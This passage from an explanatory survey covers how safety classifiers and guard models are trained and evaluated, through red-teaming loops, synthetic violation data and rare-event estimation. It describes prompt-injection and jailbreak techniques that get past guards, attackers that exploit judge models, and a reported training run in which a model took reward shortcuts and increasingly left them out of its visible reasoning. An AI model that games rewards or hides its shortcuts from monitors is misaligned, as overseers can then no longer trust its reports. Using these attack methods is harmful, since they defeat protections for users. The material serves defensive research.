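In SecTOW and in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the policy learned to resist attacks. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used red-teaming to update WARD, a guard model that checks for prompt injection in each web page an AI agent visits. They had already trained it on about 177,600 labelled pages and on 21,000 more that covered attacks aimed at the guard itself.

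They then ran a search inside a training loop. In the search, a language model received a page and a harmful goal and had up to five attempts to write an injection that the guard would pass. It could read the guard's reasoning and a record of what had worked or failed before. A validator threw out attempts that were too weak or did not match the goal. The target was ten successful attacks per website. The researchers trained the guard on these attacks and a proportionate number of harmless pages, and repeated this process three times with different websites.

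The 53 websites and simulated platforms could supply at most about 530 successful attacks, equal to 0.3% of the number of pages in the main training set, but training on these attacks made both WARD models much harder to get past. With ten attempts per page on unfamiliar websites, the attacker got past the smaller model on 28.75% of pages before this training and 5.62% after it. For the larger model, the rate fell from 21.88% to 3.12%.

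The same attacking model and validator were used in both training and testing, which probably makes these results look better than they should. In a separate test with a different attacker and ordinary text instead of web pages, attacks got past the finished guards only about 3% of the time. This suggests the protection extends beyond the original attacker and web pages, but Cao and colleagues didn't report how the guards would have done on this test without the adversarial stage.

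The finished guards interfered little with ordinary use. Across three web agents, they wrongly flagged 0.20% to 0.35% of steps, compared with 12% to 14% for an earlier guard of the same kind, and they lowered the agents' task completion rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. The false-positive rate before the adversarial stage isn't reported, so these figures measure the effect of the whole guard, not of the red-teaming alone.

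### FORK's alternating rounds

Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, trained a guard that checks an AI agent's actions, such as bank transfers, and explains each rejection. The explanation helps the agent finish the user's task safely, but an attacker can read it too. To train the guard, a language model reviews the guard's successes and failures and revises a list of written guidance, while the guard's weights stay fixed.

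Each training example paired a harmful goal with a legitimate one in the same setting, so the guard could not do well by rejecting everything. The attacker and the guard took turns updating, four times each, on 65 pairs. The guard's early updates helped most. Averaged over all versions of the attacker, the share of harmful goals achieved fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after one guard update and 32.7% after two, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% after later updates.

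The attacker's success rate against the guard it faced rose by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points in successive updates. Each training pair counts for about 1.5 points, so these gains are about one, three and one extra successes, too few to show that the attacker would have kept improving. The levelling off might come from the small training set or from the limits of written guidance, and a single run isn't enough to tell which. SecTOW also gained most in its first round, when the success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks fell from 42.8% to 5.2%, and two more rounds lowered it to 3.0%.

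On scenarios outside the training set, much of FORK's benefit was to legitimate users:

| | Harmful goals achieved | Legitimate tasks completed with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 95.0% | 81.8% |
| Untrained guard, fixed rejection message | 30.3% | 70.9% |
| Untrained guard, explains rejections | 39.3% | 71.5% |
| Trained guard, explains rejections | 31.1% | 77.9% |

The trained guard stopped attacks no better than an untrained guard that gave no explanations, but the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks was seven percentage points higher with the trained guard.

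Man and colleagues also kept every past version of the attacker and chose opponents from the whole collection. When they used only the latest version, the trained guard let the attacker achieve 36.2% of harmful goals instead of 31.1%. Keeping old attackers resembles replaying old examples, and it protects against the same danger that an old weakness will reopen while a new one is being fixed.

### Repeated variants of one failure

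Rewarding every success equally gives an attacker little incentive to find new failures once one works, so the guard may receive hundreds of versions of a single violation. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers settled on a narrow set of approaches, which may explain why their defender remained weak against the unfamiliar DAN attacks. Two techniques for varying the attacker's wording did not solve the problem, because the underlying strategy stayed much the same.

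*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports mixed results from rewarding variety directly. Some runs produced attackers that were more varied and more successful on new goals, but in others training became unstable and produced very poor attackers.

SecTOW uses a simpler method with better evidence. It measures how similar the attacker's outputs are to each other and stops training if their variety falls by 10%. Without this check, the attacker still earned high rewards, but the defender ended up far easier to attack and refused far more exam questions. The measure compares wording, though, so it could count many phrasings of one idea as variety.

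New attack ideas can also come from outside the loop. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSafety, a system whose attacker draws on a library of published methods. Without the library, the attacker's success rate fell by an average of 36.5 percentage points across three models. After the researchers added new methods and continued training, the guard missed 0.1% or less of attacks of those kinds, down from between 0.3% and 1.0%.

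EvoSafety's guard still caught all the older attacks in the test, and it interfered with ordinary use only slightly, as before. But the ordinary questions were about mathematics and general knowledge, so, like SecTOW's exam questions, they barely test how the guard treats harmless requests that sound alarming.

Near-copies can also make a retrained guard look better than it is if some are in the training set and others are in the test set. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard whose developers keep all variants from one attack campaign in the same data split.

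### Attackers that exploit the judge

An attacker can earn rewards without causing harm by finding inputs that make the judge wrongly report a violation. This is overoptimisation again, with the attacker as the policy and the judge as the score. In an EvoSafety experiment, the attacker's reward kept rising while its prompts drifted away from the harmful requests it was supposed to pursue. One request asked for somebody's social security number, but the attacker's eventual prompt contained only instructions for formatting an answer.

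The remedy was to withhold the reward unless the prompt stayed close enough to the original request:

reward = judge's score if similarity(prompt, request) > *τ*, otherwise 0

Here *τ* is a threshold the developers choose. The software can check the similarity before it runs the defender, which saves computation. But a high threshold could also exclude a real attack that disguises the request well.

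Zhang, Li and colleagues then tested the finished attacker with a second judge. Qwen3Guard, which had supplied the rewards, counted 92.8% of attacks as successful, and GPT-4.1 counted 86.3%. GPT-4.1 therefore classified as harmless at least 7% of the attacks that Qwen3Guard counted as successful. The gap doesn't prove that the attacker was still exploiting Qwen3Guard, because the two judges disagreed even more about some attacks from other methods. But a developer who used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as labels would add many disputed examples to the training set.

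When the judge raises a false alarm, a person can at least check the example. But a violation that the judge misses earns no reward, so the attacker learns to stop producing it. If the judge resembles the classifier, the attacker will tend to avoid the violations that the classifier most needs in its training data.

FORK avoids much of this by using a program to check what happened. For example, the program can check whether a bank transfer went to the attacker's account, whatever the agent or the attacker wrote about it. This works for actions with recorded effects but not for judging whether a paragraph is abusive. For such judgements, *Persona Guardrail* describes a stronger model that labels each interaction without seeing the guard's decision. Independent reviewers then settle disagreements between the model and the guard, and check a sample of the cases on which they agreed.

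### Failures that ordinary users do not cause

Red-teaming can fill a training set with violations that hardly anyone commits. The crowdworkers in 2019 avoided obvious offensive words because the classifier already caught them, but many ordinary users still type those words. A classifier trained only on the crowdworkers' examples could get worse at the easy cases. That is a good reason to keep the older comments in the training set, as those researchers did.

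The rate of failure under attack is also a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Man and colleagues tested two leading AI agents without a guard. Prewritten attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. An attacker that could adapt, make five attempts and alter more of what the agent read succeeded in 66% to 74% of scenarios. Neither figure measures how often customers would encounter a violation, which developers can learn only from a sample of real traffic.

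Developers can bring the search closer to ordinary use by starting it from everyday tasks. *GPT-Red* describes how OpenAI converts the everyday tasks on which it trains its models into red-team tasks, for example by letting the attacker edit one file or one tool's result partway through, so that attacks appear during the kind of work the model normally does. *Persona Guardrail* adds a final check, in which developers test each update on examples from real use as well as on attacks before accepting it.

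A search can also start from a failure that has already happened. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed guard that its developers updated over six rounds. Each round began with a confirmed problem, and a language model then wrote matching harmful and harmless examples to train the next version.

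## Can a language model write the missing examples?

Red-teaming produces a new violation only when an attack succeeds. A language model can write violations from a description of what the rules forbid, so the supply of examples no longer depends on how often the policy fails. Anthropic has used this method to build classifiers that held up well under thousands of hours of attack. But generated examples cover only the harms somebody thought to describe, and they can differ from real violations in ways that mislead a classifier.

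### Finding a model that will write violations

The policy itself is usually a poor source of violations because it has been trained to refuse, but the violation rate varies by model. *GR-SAP* (2026) tested four language models on prompts from four safety datasets and found that, on average, OLMo2 gave harmful responses 0.60% of the time and Mistral 37.25%. At those rates, a developer who wanted 120 violations would need about 20,000 responses from OLMo2 but only about 320 from Mistral.

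Refusals can also distort the training data. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) examines a detector trained on a language model's internal activations. Its harmful examples were requests the model had refused and its harmless examples were requests it had answered, so the detector could succeed by predicting refusals. The original recipe tries to prevent this by adding harmful requests the model answered. But safety-trained models answered so few that refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful examples for 14 of 15 models.

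Developers therefore use other sources:

- **Models without refusal training.** Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which has learned to help with any request. The Qwen team uses base models, and the developers of *UniGuard* (2026) use an uncensored model.
- **Older checkpoints.** These are saved copies of the policy from before its safety training. The starting policy in Safe RLHF gave harmful responses about 22 times as often as the final one.
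- **Templates.** Software fills the gaps in prepared sentences. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, first have a language model expand a list of risky concepts, then insert these into templates and vary the style.
- **Known cases.** A model rewrites a violation that somebody has already found, changing its wording, language or subject.

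A classifier may learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of whether the response is harmful. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that developers often use safety-trained models to write harmless responses and other models to write harmful ones. In one public training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled harmless. Classifiers trained on such data partly learned to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, even when the rest of the response was harmful.

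Two guards trained on a different dataset showed this weakness much less. The dataset's developers had added 5,200 safe responses that did more than refuse, for example by explaining a risk or offering other help. The guards differed in other ways too, so the added responses may not account for the whole improvement.

### How Anthropic's method works

Anthropic designed its *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. The method has five steps:

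1. People write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories in plain language. For chemical weapons, the harmless categories include school chemistry and the uses of common medicines.
2. A helpful-only model writes requests across the categories, then harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. The wording changes, but the meaning and the label should stay the same.
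4. Developers add ordinary harmless text from contractors and train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.
5. They set the thresholds within limits on false positives, then test the system on attacks that include disguises absent from the training data.

The output classifier produces a score after every token (a word or part of a word), so the system can stop a response before it is complete. Because the system cannot take that decision back, the highest score so far is the one that matters. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, since each example then corrects the score at only one position. The researchers therefore trained on a mixture:

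*p<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − *ω*) × (score at token *t*) + *ω* × (highest score up to token *t*)

The weight *ω* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. In about 1.2% of 10,000 test responses to attacks, the system stopped too late to prevent harmful information from appearing.

The first version was robust but impractical. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the classifiers would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service.

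For a second version, limited to chemical weapons, the researchers greatly expanded the harmless categories, used more training data and disguises, and built the classifiers from a smaller model. Automated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

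The human attackers had targeted the first version, so the 5% figure doesn't measure how well the second would hold up against people who adapt to it. Refusals rose only slightly, but the effect on specialists is much larger. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions in one chemistry test but 26% in a more difficult one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

### Why rules reduce the dependence on the policy

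Anthropic's method breaks the feedback loop between policy and classifier because a separate model generates the violations from the constitution. If the policy's violation rate falls from 2% to 0.01%, developers can still generate as many examples as before. They can also generate examples of old harms for every retraining, which should protect the classifier against forgetting them. And they can add a new harm to the constitution before the policy has produced it.

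Other developers have applied the idea to their own rules. *BARRED* (2026) starts from a task description and a few unlabelled examples. It breaks the task into dimensions along which examples can vary, and language models debate whether each label is right. Small guard models trained on the results matched or beat much larger models on four tasks. Experiments that removed parts of the method showed that both the varied dimensions and the debate were needed for good training data.

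An output classifier still depends partly on the policy because it has to judge text the policy writes, and the policy's style may differ from the generator's. Attackers can also change how a harm appears without changing the harm, which caused problems for Anthropic's design.

### What the 2026 successor changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that Anthropic's researchers found by attacking the earlier design. Some attacks scattered a harmful request among harmless text. Others had the model answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. The output classifier did not receive the question, so extra training examples could not supply the information it lacked.

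The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the request. They then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the exchange classifier. Finally, they replaced the front classifier with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal numbers, and combined the probe's score with the exchange classifier's score on suspicious exchanges.

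People attacked each system with eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
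| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing: it uses less than one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the earlier design, attackers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed in their questions, rewards and guarded models.

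Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the reward programme had found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but only with automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do. Their evidence is that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores were with each other. A second detector helps only when it is wrong about different cases. If two detectors each miss 10% of violations, 1% get past both when their errors are fully independent, but 10% do when they miss the same ones.

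Averaging the probe's score with a small classifier's score stopped more attacks than using either alone or pairing two separate classifiers. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked almost as well. All the detectors learned from the same kind of generated data, so the difference probably came from the probe's input, which is the guarded model's own representation of the text.

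### Rapid Response: from one example to a thousand

A constitution describes harms in advance. When an attacker disguises a harmful request in a way nobody expected, developers can use the first known example to generate more. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six jailbreak strategies. They gave a language model one successful example of each strategy and asked it to summarise the strategy, then apply it to other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. They trained a guard model on the results and an equal number of harmless prompts, then reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged.

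The retrained guard cut the success rate of attacks like the examples by a factor of more than 240, and that of unfamiliar versions by a factor of more than 15. The unfamiliar versions were changed forms of known strategies, such as a different code for hiding the request, so the second figure doesn't measure how the guard would handle a new strategy.

The generated variants accounted for much of the gain. When the researchers trained the guard on the original examples repeated many times, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both kinds of test. With the same amount of training data but 1,000 generated variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%, so the improvement came from variety. Using the strongest available model to write the variants, instead of the weakest, cut the success rate by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily as the models got stronger.

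Some variants were faulty. In one, the generator turned a request for a weapon into a request for a device to warn people of an emergency, yet the variant still counted as an attack. The method also needs somebody to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slower check would identify harmful responses after users had received them, so the method would have no example of an attack that this check also missed.

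Later systems, such as the memory-based guard of Choi and colleagues, pair each known attack with harmless examples. Where a benchmark had no harmless examples, the researchers had a language model write a request that the guard should allow, similar to the attack in topic and style.

### Safe look-alikes

A classifier trained on violations and ordinary text can do well by learning which words are alarming. Suppose 300 of 1,000 violations contain the word "kill", compared with 3 of 1,000 ordinary prompts. The word is 100 times as common in violations as in ordinary prompts, so its presence multiplies the odds of a violation by 100. Generating another 1,000 violations of the same kind leaves that ratio unchanged. But if developers add 297 safe prompts containing "kill", the word appears in 300 of 1,297 safe prompts, or 23%. It is then 1.3 times as common in violations as in safe prompts, so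 the classifier has to use the rest of the prompt.

One message might threaten to kill a neighbour, while another asks how to kill a frozen computer program. A classifier that relies on the word "kill" scores both alike, so no threshold classifies both correctly. Training on the pair pushes the scores apart, which the classifier can only do by using a difference between the messages, such as whether the target is a person or a program.

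The choice of harmful and safe examples determines which shortcut the pair removes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the example of pairing a request to make a bomb with a request to make a cake. This pair teaches the classifier that "how to make" is not a sign of danger, but the word "bomb" still appears only in the violation. To stop the classifier from relying on that word, developers would need a safe example that contains it, such as a question about the history of bomb disposal.

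*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes 18 types of safe look-alike, including words with two meanings, fiction, satire, historical discussion and professional contexts. The developers created them to make a language model refuse less, but the same types could work for a classifier. They also removed any prompt that an existing guard flagged as harmful. This is a sensible way to catch harmful prompts, but it also removes safe prompts that the guard wrongly flags, which are among the most useful for correcting a classifier. A person could review the removed prompts and put the safe ones back.

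Training on safe look-alikes reduces false positives at a fixed threshold but may also reduce recall. Developers can then lower the threshold until the false-positive rate returns to its limit, and recall may end up higher than before. This probably explains why, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, adding examples from the harmless categories improved robustness by over 40% even though the training data already contained plenty of ordinary harmless text. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding harmless topics that one version refused too often and adding them to the next version's constitution.

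Look-alikes can be too similar to violations. The researchers left automated red-teaming data out of the second version because many of its "harmless" examples were so close to the harmful categories that the labels were unreliable.

### When difficult examples are wrongly labelled

Ilin and colleagues, at Apple, used reinforcement learning to reward a generator for producing examples that the current classifier found difficult. The reward was the classifier's loss, which for each example is

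loss = −ln(probability the classifier gives to the stated label)

A difficult but correctly labelled violation might receive a probability of 30%, for a reward of 1.2, while an obvious violation labelled "safe" might receive 1%, for a reward of 4.6. The generator therefore got higher rewards for wrong labels than for difficult examples, and it soon began writing unsafe prompts under the "safe" label and safe prompts under the "unsafe" one. With less restrictive training methods, its output also became much less varied.

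Checking labels with several models reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. The Qwen team's voting system had an F1 score of just over 0.9 against human labels, and the team acknowledges that errors remained in the training data.

### How well do generated examples match real ones?

Ilin and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They fine-tuned a generator on difficult examples from existing datasets, had it write 10,000 new ones, and used these for further training of a small classifier that had already learned from the existing datasets. The results were mixed:

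| | F1 before | F1 after | Area under precision-recall curve, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (real user prompts) | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
| WildGuard | 0.818 | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.914 |

On ToxicChat, the classifier became better at ranking violations above safe prompts but made worse decisions at its threshold. The generated examples may have shifted its scores, in which case resetting the threshold on real labelled prompts could recover some of the loss. The experiment didn't include a version with 10,000 extra real examples, so we can't tell whether real or generated examples help more. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, labelled production data helped far more than synthetic data, although the amounts and starting points differed.

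Tests made by the same process as the training data can overstate how well a classifier handles other examples. All four guards in *SingGuard-NSFA* scored at least 94% F1 on tests from the developers' own pipeline, but the largest scored 91.3% on examples adapted from five outside benchmarks. The true gap may be wider, because violations made up 67% of the outside test and 46% of the developers' test of user requests, and a higher share of violations by itself raises F1. The developers' tests also left out any example on which fewer than four of seven models agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

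*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports a similar danger with images. Neural networks could easily tell generated images from real ones, even when people could not, and a network could do well on generated images but badly on real ones. Developers who compared networks only on generated images would have missed this. Text may behave differently, but developers should still use real examples to choose the classifier and its threshold, even if they have too few to train on.

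Developers can also try to make the generated text more realistic. *Backprompting* (2025) describes a way to generate examples that resemble the production output of a system that might give health advice. SingGuard's developers used 74 language models to vary the writing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve Anthropic's classifiers.

Examples from different language models can vary in style but still have the same gaps in content, because the models learn from much of the same text. If a new slang term for a drug is missing from that text, the models won't use it in their examples, and a classifier built from a similar model is unlikely to recognise it. Combining a probe with a separate classifier gives only limited protection, since both may miss a harm that is absent from the constitution. Experts can fill some of these gaps by writing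 new rules, and even a few real violations from a random sample can show which rules are missing.

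## How can anyone tell whether the classifier is still accurate?

If a developer reads a random sample of outputs and finds no violations, that only puts an upper limit on the violation rate. If the true rate is *p*, a sample of *n* outputs contains no violations with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This probability is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, so a sample with no violations rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*. After 3,000 outputs with no violations, the rate could still be 0.1%, which would be 1,000 violations a day on a service that produces a million outputs a day.

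Recall is even harder to measure. Suppose a policy produces a million outputs, of which 100 are violations, and the classifier catches 90 and misses 10. If reviewers audit 10,000 of the unflagged outputs at random, they will find 0.1 missed violations on average, so about nine audits in ten will find none. By the 3/*n* bound, an audit that finds none is consistent with as many as 300 missed violations in the million outputs, so recall could be anything from 23% to 100%.

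A much worse classifier could pass the same audit. If the classifier had missed 90 violations instead of 10, its recall would be 50%, but reviewers would still find none of them 41% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the original ten, reviewers would need to read about 259,000 outputs. At 30 seconds each, that is more than a year's work for one person.

### Searching where earlier versions failed

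Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) found a way to learn more from each test. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, they tested agents that drove a simulated car and agents that kept a simulated human body standing. A driving agent failed if it hit a wall, and a humanoid agent failed if it fell. Each test began with a random track shape or body pose.

After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell only once in every 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random tests would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls. The finished agent fell too rarely for its falls to show which poses were dangerous. But earlier versions had fallen much more often, and the researchers had the records from training. They used those records to train a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability *f*(*x*) that the agent will fail from starting condition *x*.

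To find a failure, the software drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median for five agents of each kind:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes needed with random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes needed with the failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
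| Reduction in time, including training the predictor | 27-fold | 61-fold |

The saving in time was smaller than the saving in episodes because training the predictor took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. For a harm classifier, the saving in episodes is the better guide, because each test may need a human label and labels cost more than computing.

A search like this makes failures look far more common than they are. To estimate the true failure rate, Uesato and colleagues chose starting conditions at random but favoured risky ones, then corrected for the unequal odds:

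estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *W<sub>t</sub>C<sub>t</sub>*, where *W<sub>t</sub>* = *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) / *q*(*x<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *C<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the agent fails in test *t* and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*) is how often a starting condition occurs naturally, and *q*(*x*) is how often the tests use it. As with Pinterest's sampling, the estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as every condition that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected.

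A good predictor makes the estimate vary less from one set of tests to the next. The variation is smallest when *f*(*x*) is the true failure probability and

*q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*) × √*f*(*x*)

Suppose 1% of starting conditions are hard and cause failure 1% of the time, while the rest cause failure once in a million. In 10,000 random tests, the agent would fail about once. A hard condition is 10,000 times as risky as an easy one, so the square-root rule gives it 100 times the sampling weight, and about half the tests use hard conditions. The agent then fails about 50 times. Because the tests use hard conditions about 50 times as often as they occur naturally, each of these failures counts as about one-fiftieth of a failure. Together they count as about one failure in 10,000 tests, which is the correct rate.

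The researchers wanted an estimate of the failure rate that was within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. With random testing, this took 11,000 episodes for driving and 510,000 for the humanoid. With the predictor, it took 750 and 15,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating the rate accurately requires testing every kind of failure.

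The method assumes that old and new agents fail in related ways. The predictor can overestimate every risk by the same factor without changing which conditions are tested most, but it must assign higher risk to the riskier conditions. If the new agent fails under conditions with a low predicted risk, most sets of tests will miss the failure and underestimate the failure rate, while an occasional set will include it and greatly overestimate the rate. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

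The assumption is less safe for a harm classifier than it was for the humanoid, because training mainly removes the violations the classifier recognises and may leave quite different ones.

### Rare outputs from language models

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so a prompt that looks safe after several tries may still sometimes produce a violation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next word, a judge model flagged its responses to 1.6% of the requests as harmful. When 10,000 responses to each request were sampled randomly, the judge flagged at least one response to 74.0% of the requests. Some of these may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would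 flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if every response were safe.

To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This is the same correction Uesato and colleagues used, applied to responses instead of starting conditions. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

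The estimates also varied greatly with wording. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one rewording with the same meaning, the chance was 19%. So a developer can't assume that a low rate for one prompt applies to similar ones.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) have since estimated much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They changed the model's weights instead of its activations, which required no examples of the rare event. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. But that result comes from events that software can verify exactly, such as whether certain tokens appear, and the largest model they tested had 2.6 billion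 parameters. They also warn that if the altered model rarely produces some form of the event, the few samples containing it get enormous weights in the estimate and make it unreliable.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered model. The software pauses partway through a batch of responses, copies the ones that seem likely to end in a violation, and drops some of the others. Suppose there are eight unfinished responses, each with a weight of 1/8, and one looks dangerous. The software might replace that one with four copies, each with a weight of 1/32, and keep four of the other seven, each with a weight of 7/32. The weights still add up to 1, and the final estimate is correct on average even if the software copies the wrong responses. Developers can also reuse the same samples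 if a company changes its definition of a violation.

Developers can also extrapolate from a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce a dangerous answer, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. This works only if real users send the same kinds of queries as those in the test, so the forecasts don't cover new kinds of attack.

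These methods estimate how often a policy produces violations, not how many of those violations a classifier misses. Developers could adapt them to estimate misses by counting only responses that the classifier passes but a trusted judge calls violations. Such responses would be even rarer than violations overall, and the estimate would depend heavily on the judge.

### Three reasons for a falling count

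Developers can more easily track how many violations the classifier catches each week, but this number depends on three things:

violations caught = risky requests × violation rate on those requests × recall

If any one of them halves, so does the number caught:

| | Risky requests | Violation rate on them | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 10% | 90% | 900 | 100 |
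| Safer policy | 10,000 | 5% | 90% | 450 | 50 |
| Fewer risky requests | 5,000 | 10% | 90% | 450 | 50 |
| Worse classifier | 10,000 | 10% | 45% | 450 | 550 |

The weekly count is the same in the last three rows, but with the worse classifier, more than five times as many violations get through as before. Sending the policy the same risky prompts every week would hold the first factor steady, and testing the classifier on stored violations would show whether it still detects them.

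A small training run at Google shows how misleading a falling count can be. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned reward without properly doing the task, and the training put pressure on its written reasoning as well as on its solutions. Over the run, words associated with these shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, so a monitor that counted those words would have reported a large improvement.

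But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. The researchers couldn't have determined the size or direction of the effect from the reasoning alone, so they also needed evidence from the solutions.

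### How reliable are model judges?

Estimating recall requires deciding which outputs are violations, and many researchers now use a language model as the judge. *SARSteer* (2025) reports a favourable case, in which people labelled 500 responses from audio-language models without seeing the judge's verdicts. Its verdicts matched theirs on 90.8% of the responses. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. If 0.1% of outputs were violations, a judge with these error rates would raise about 140 false alarms for each violation it caught.

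Automatic judges do worse on difficult cases. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses a set of 240 responses that deliberately includes many on which automatic judges disagreed. Two of the researchers labelled the responses and settled their disagreements. They considered 132 clearly safe or clearly harmful, and on these GPT-4o was right 78% of the time and Llama Guard 77%. Both would probably do better on ordinary responses. The other 108 were ambiguous or only partly harmful, so even careful people could not sort them into two classes.

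Attacks make the problem worse because an attack that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the judge flags will collect many of the judge's false alarms. Of the flagged responses that people checked for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, only 22% were harmful.

Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Three of the judges in that study were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have been about the same in both cases.

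High agreement can also be meaningless when violations are rare. Two judges that each flagged a random 1% of outputs would agree on 98% of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore measured agreement beyond chance. It found that judges were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

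If developers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula, which in terms of the judge's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* is

estimated violation rate = (share of outputs the judge flags − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Developers need human-labeled examples to measure *r*, the share of violations the judge flags, and *f*, its false-positive rate. Suppose *r* is 90%, *f* is 5% and the true violation rate is 0.1%. The judge flags 5.085% of outputs, and the correction formula recovers the true rate. But if a new policy's writing style raises *f* to 6% and the developers still use 5%, the formula gives 1.3%, which is 13 times too high. If *f* falls to 4% instead, the formula gives a negative rate. The correction is therefore little use for rare violations unless the false-positive rate is very low or the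 developers know it very precisely.

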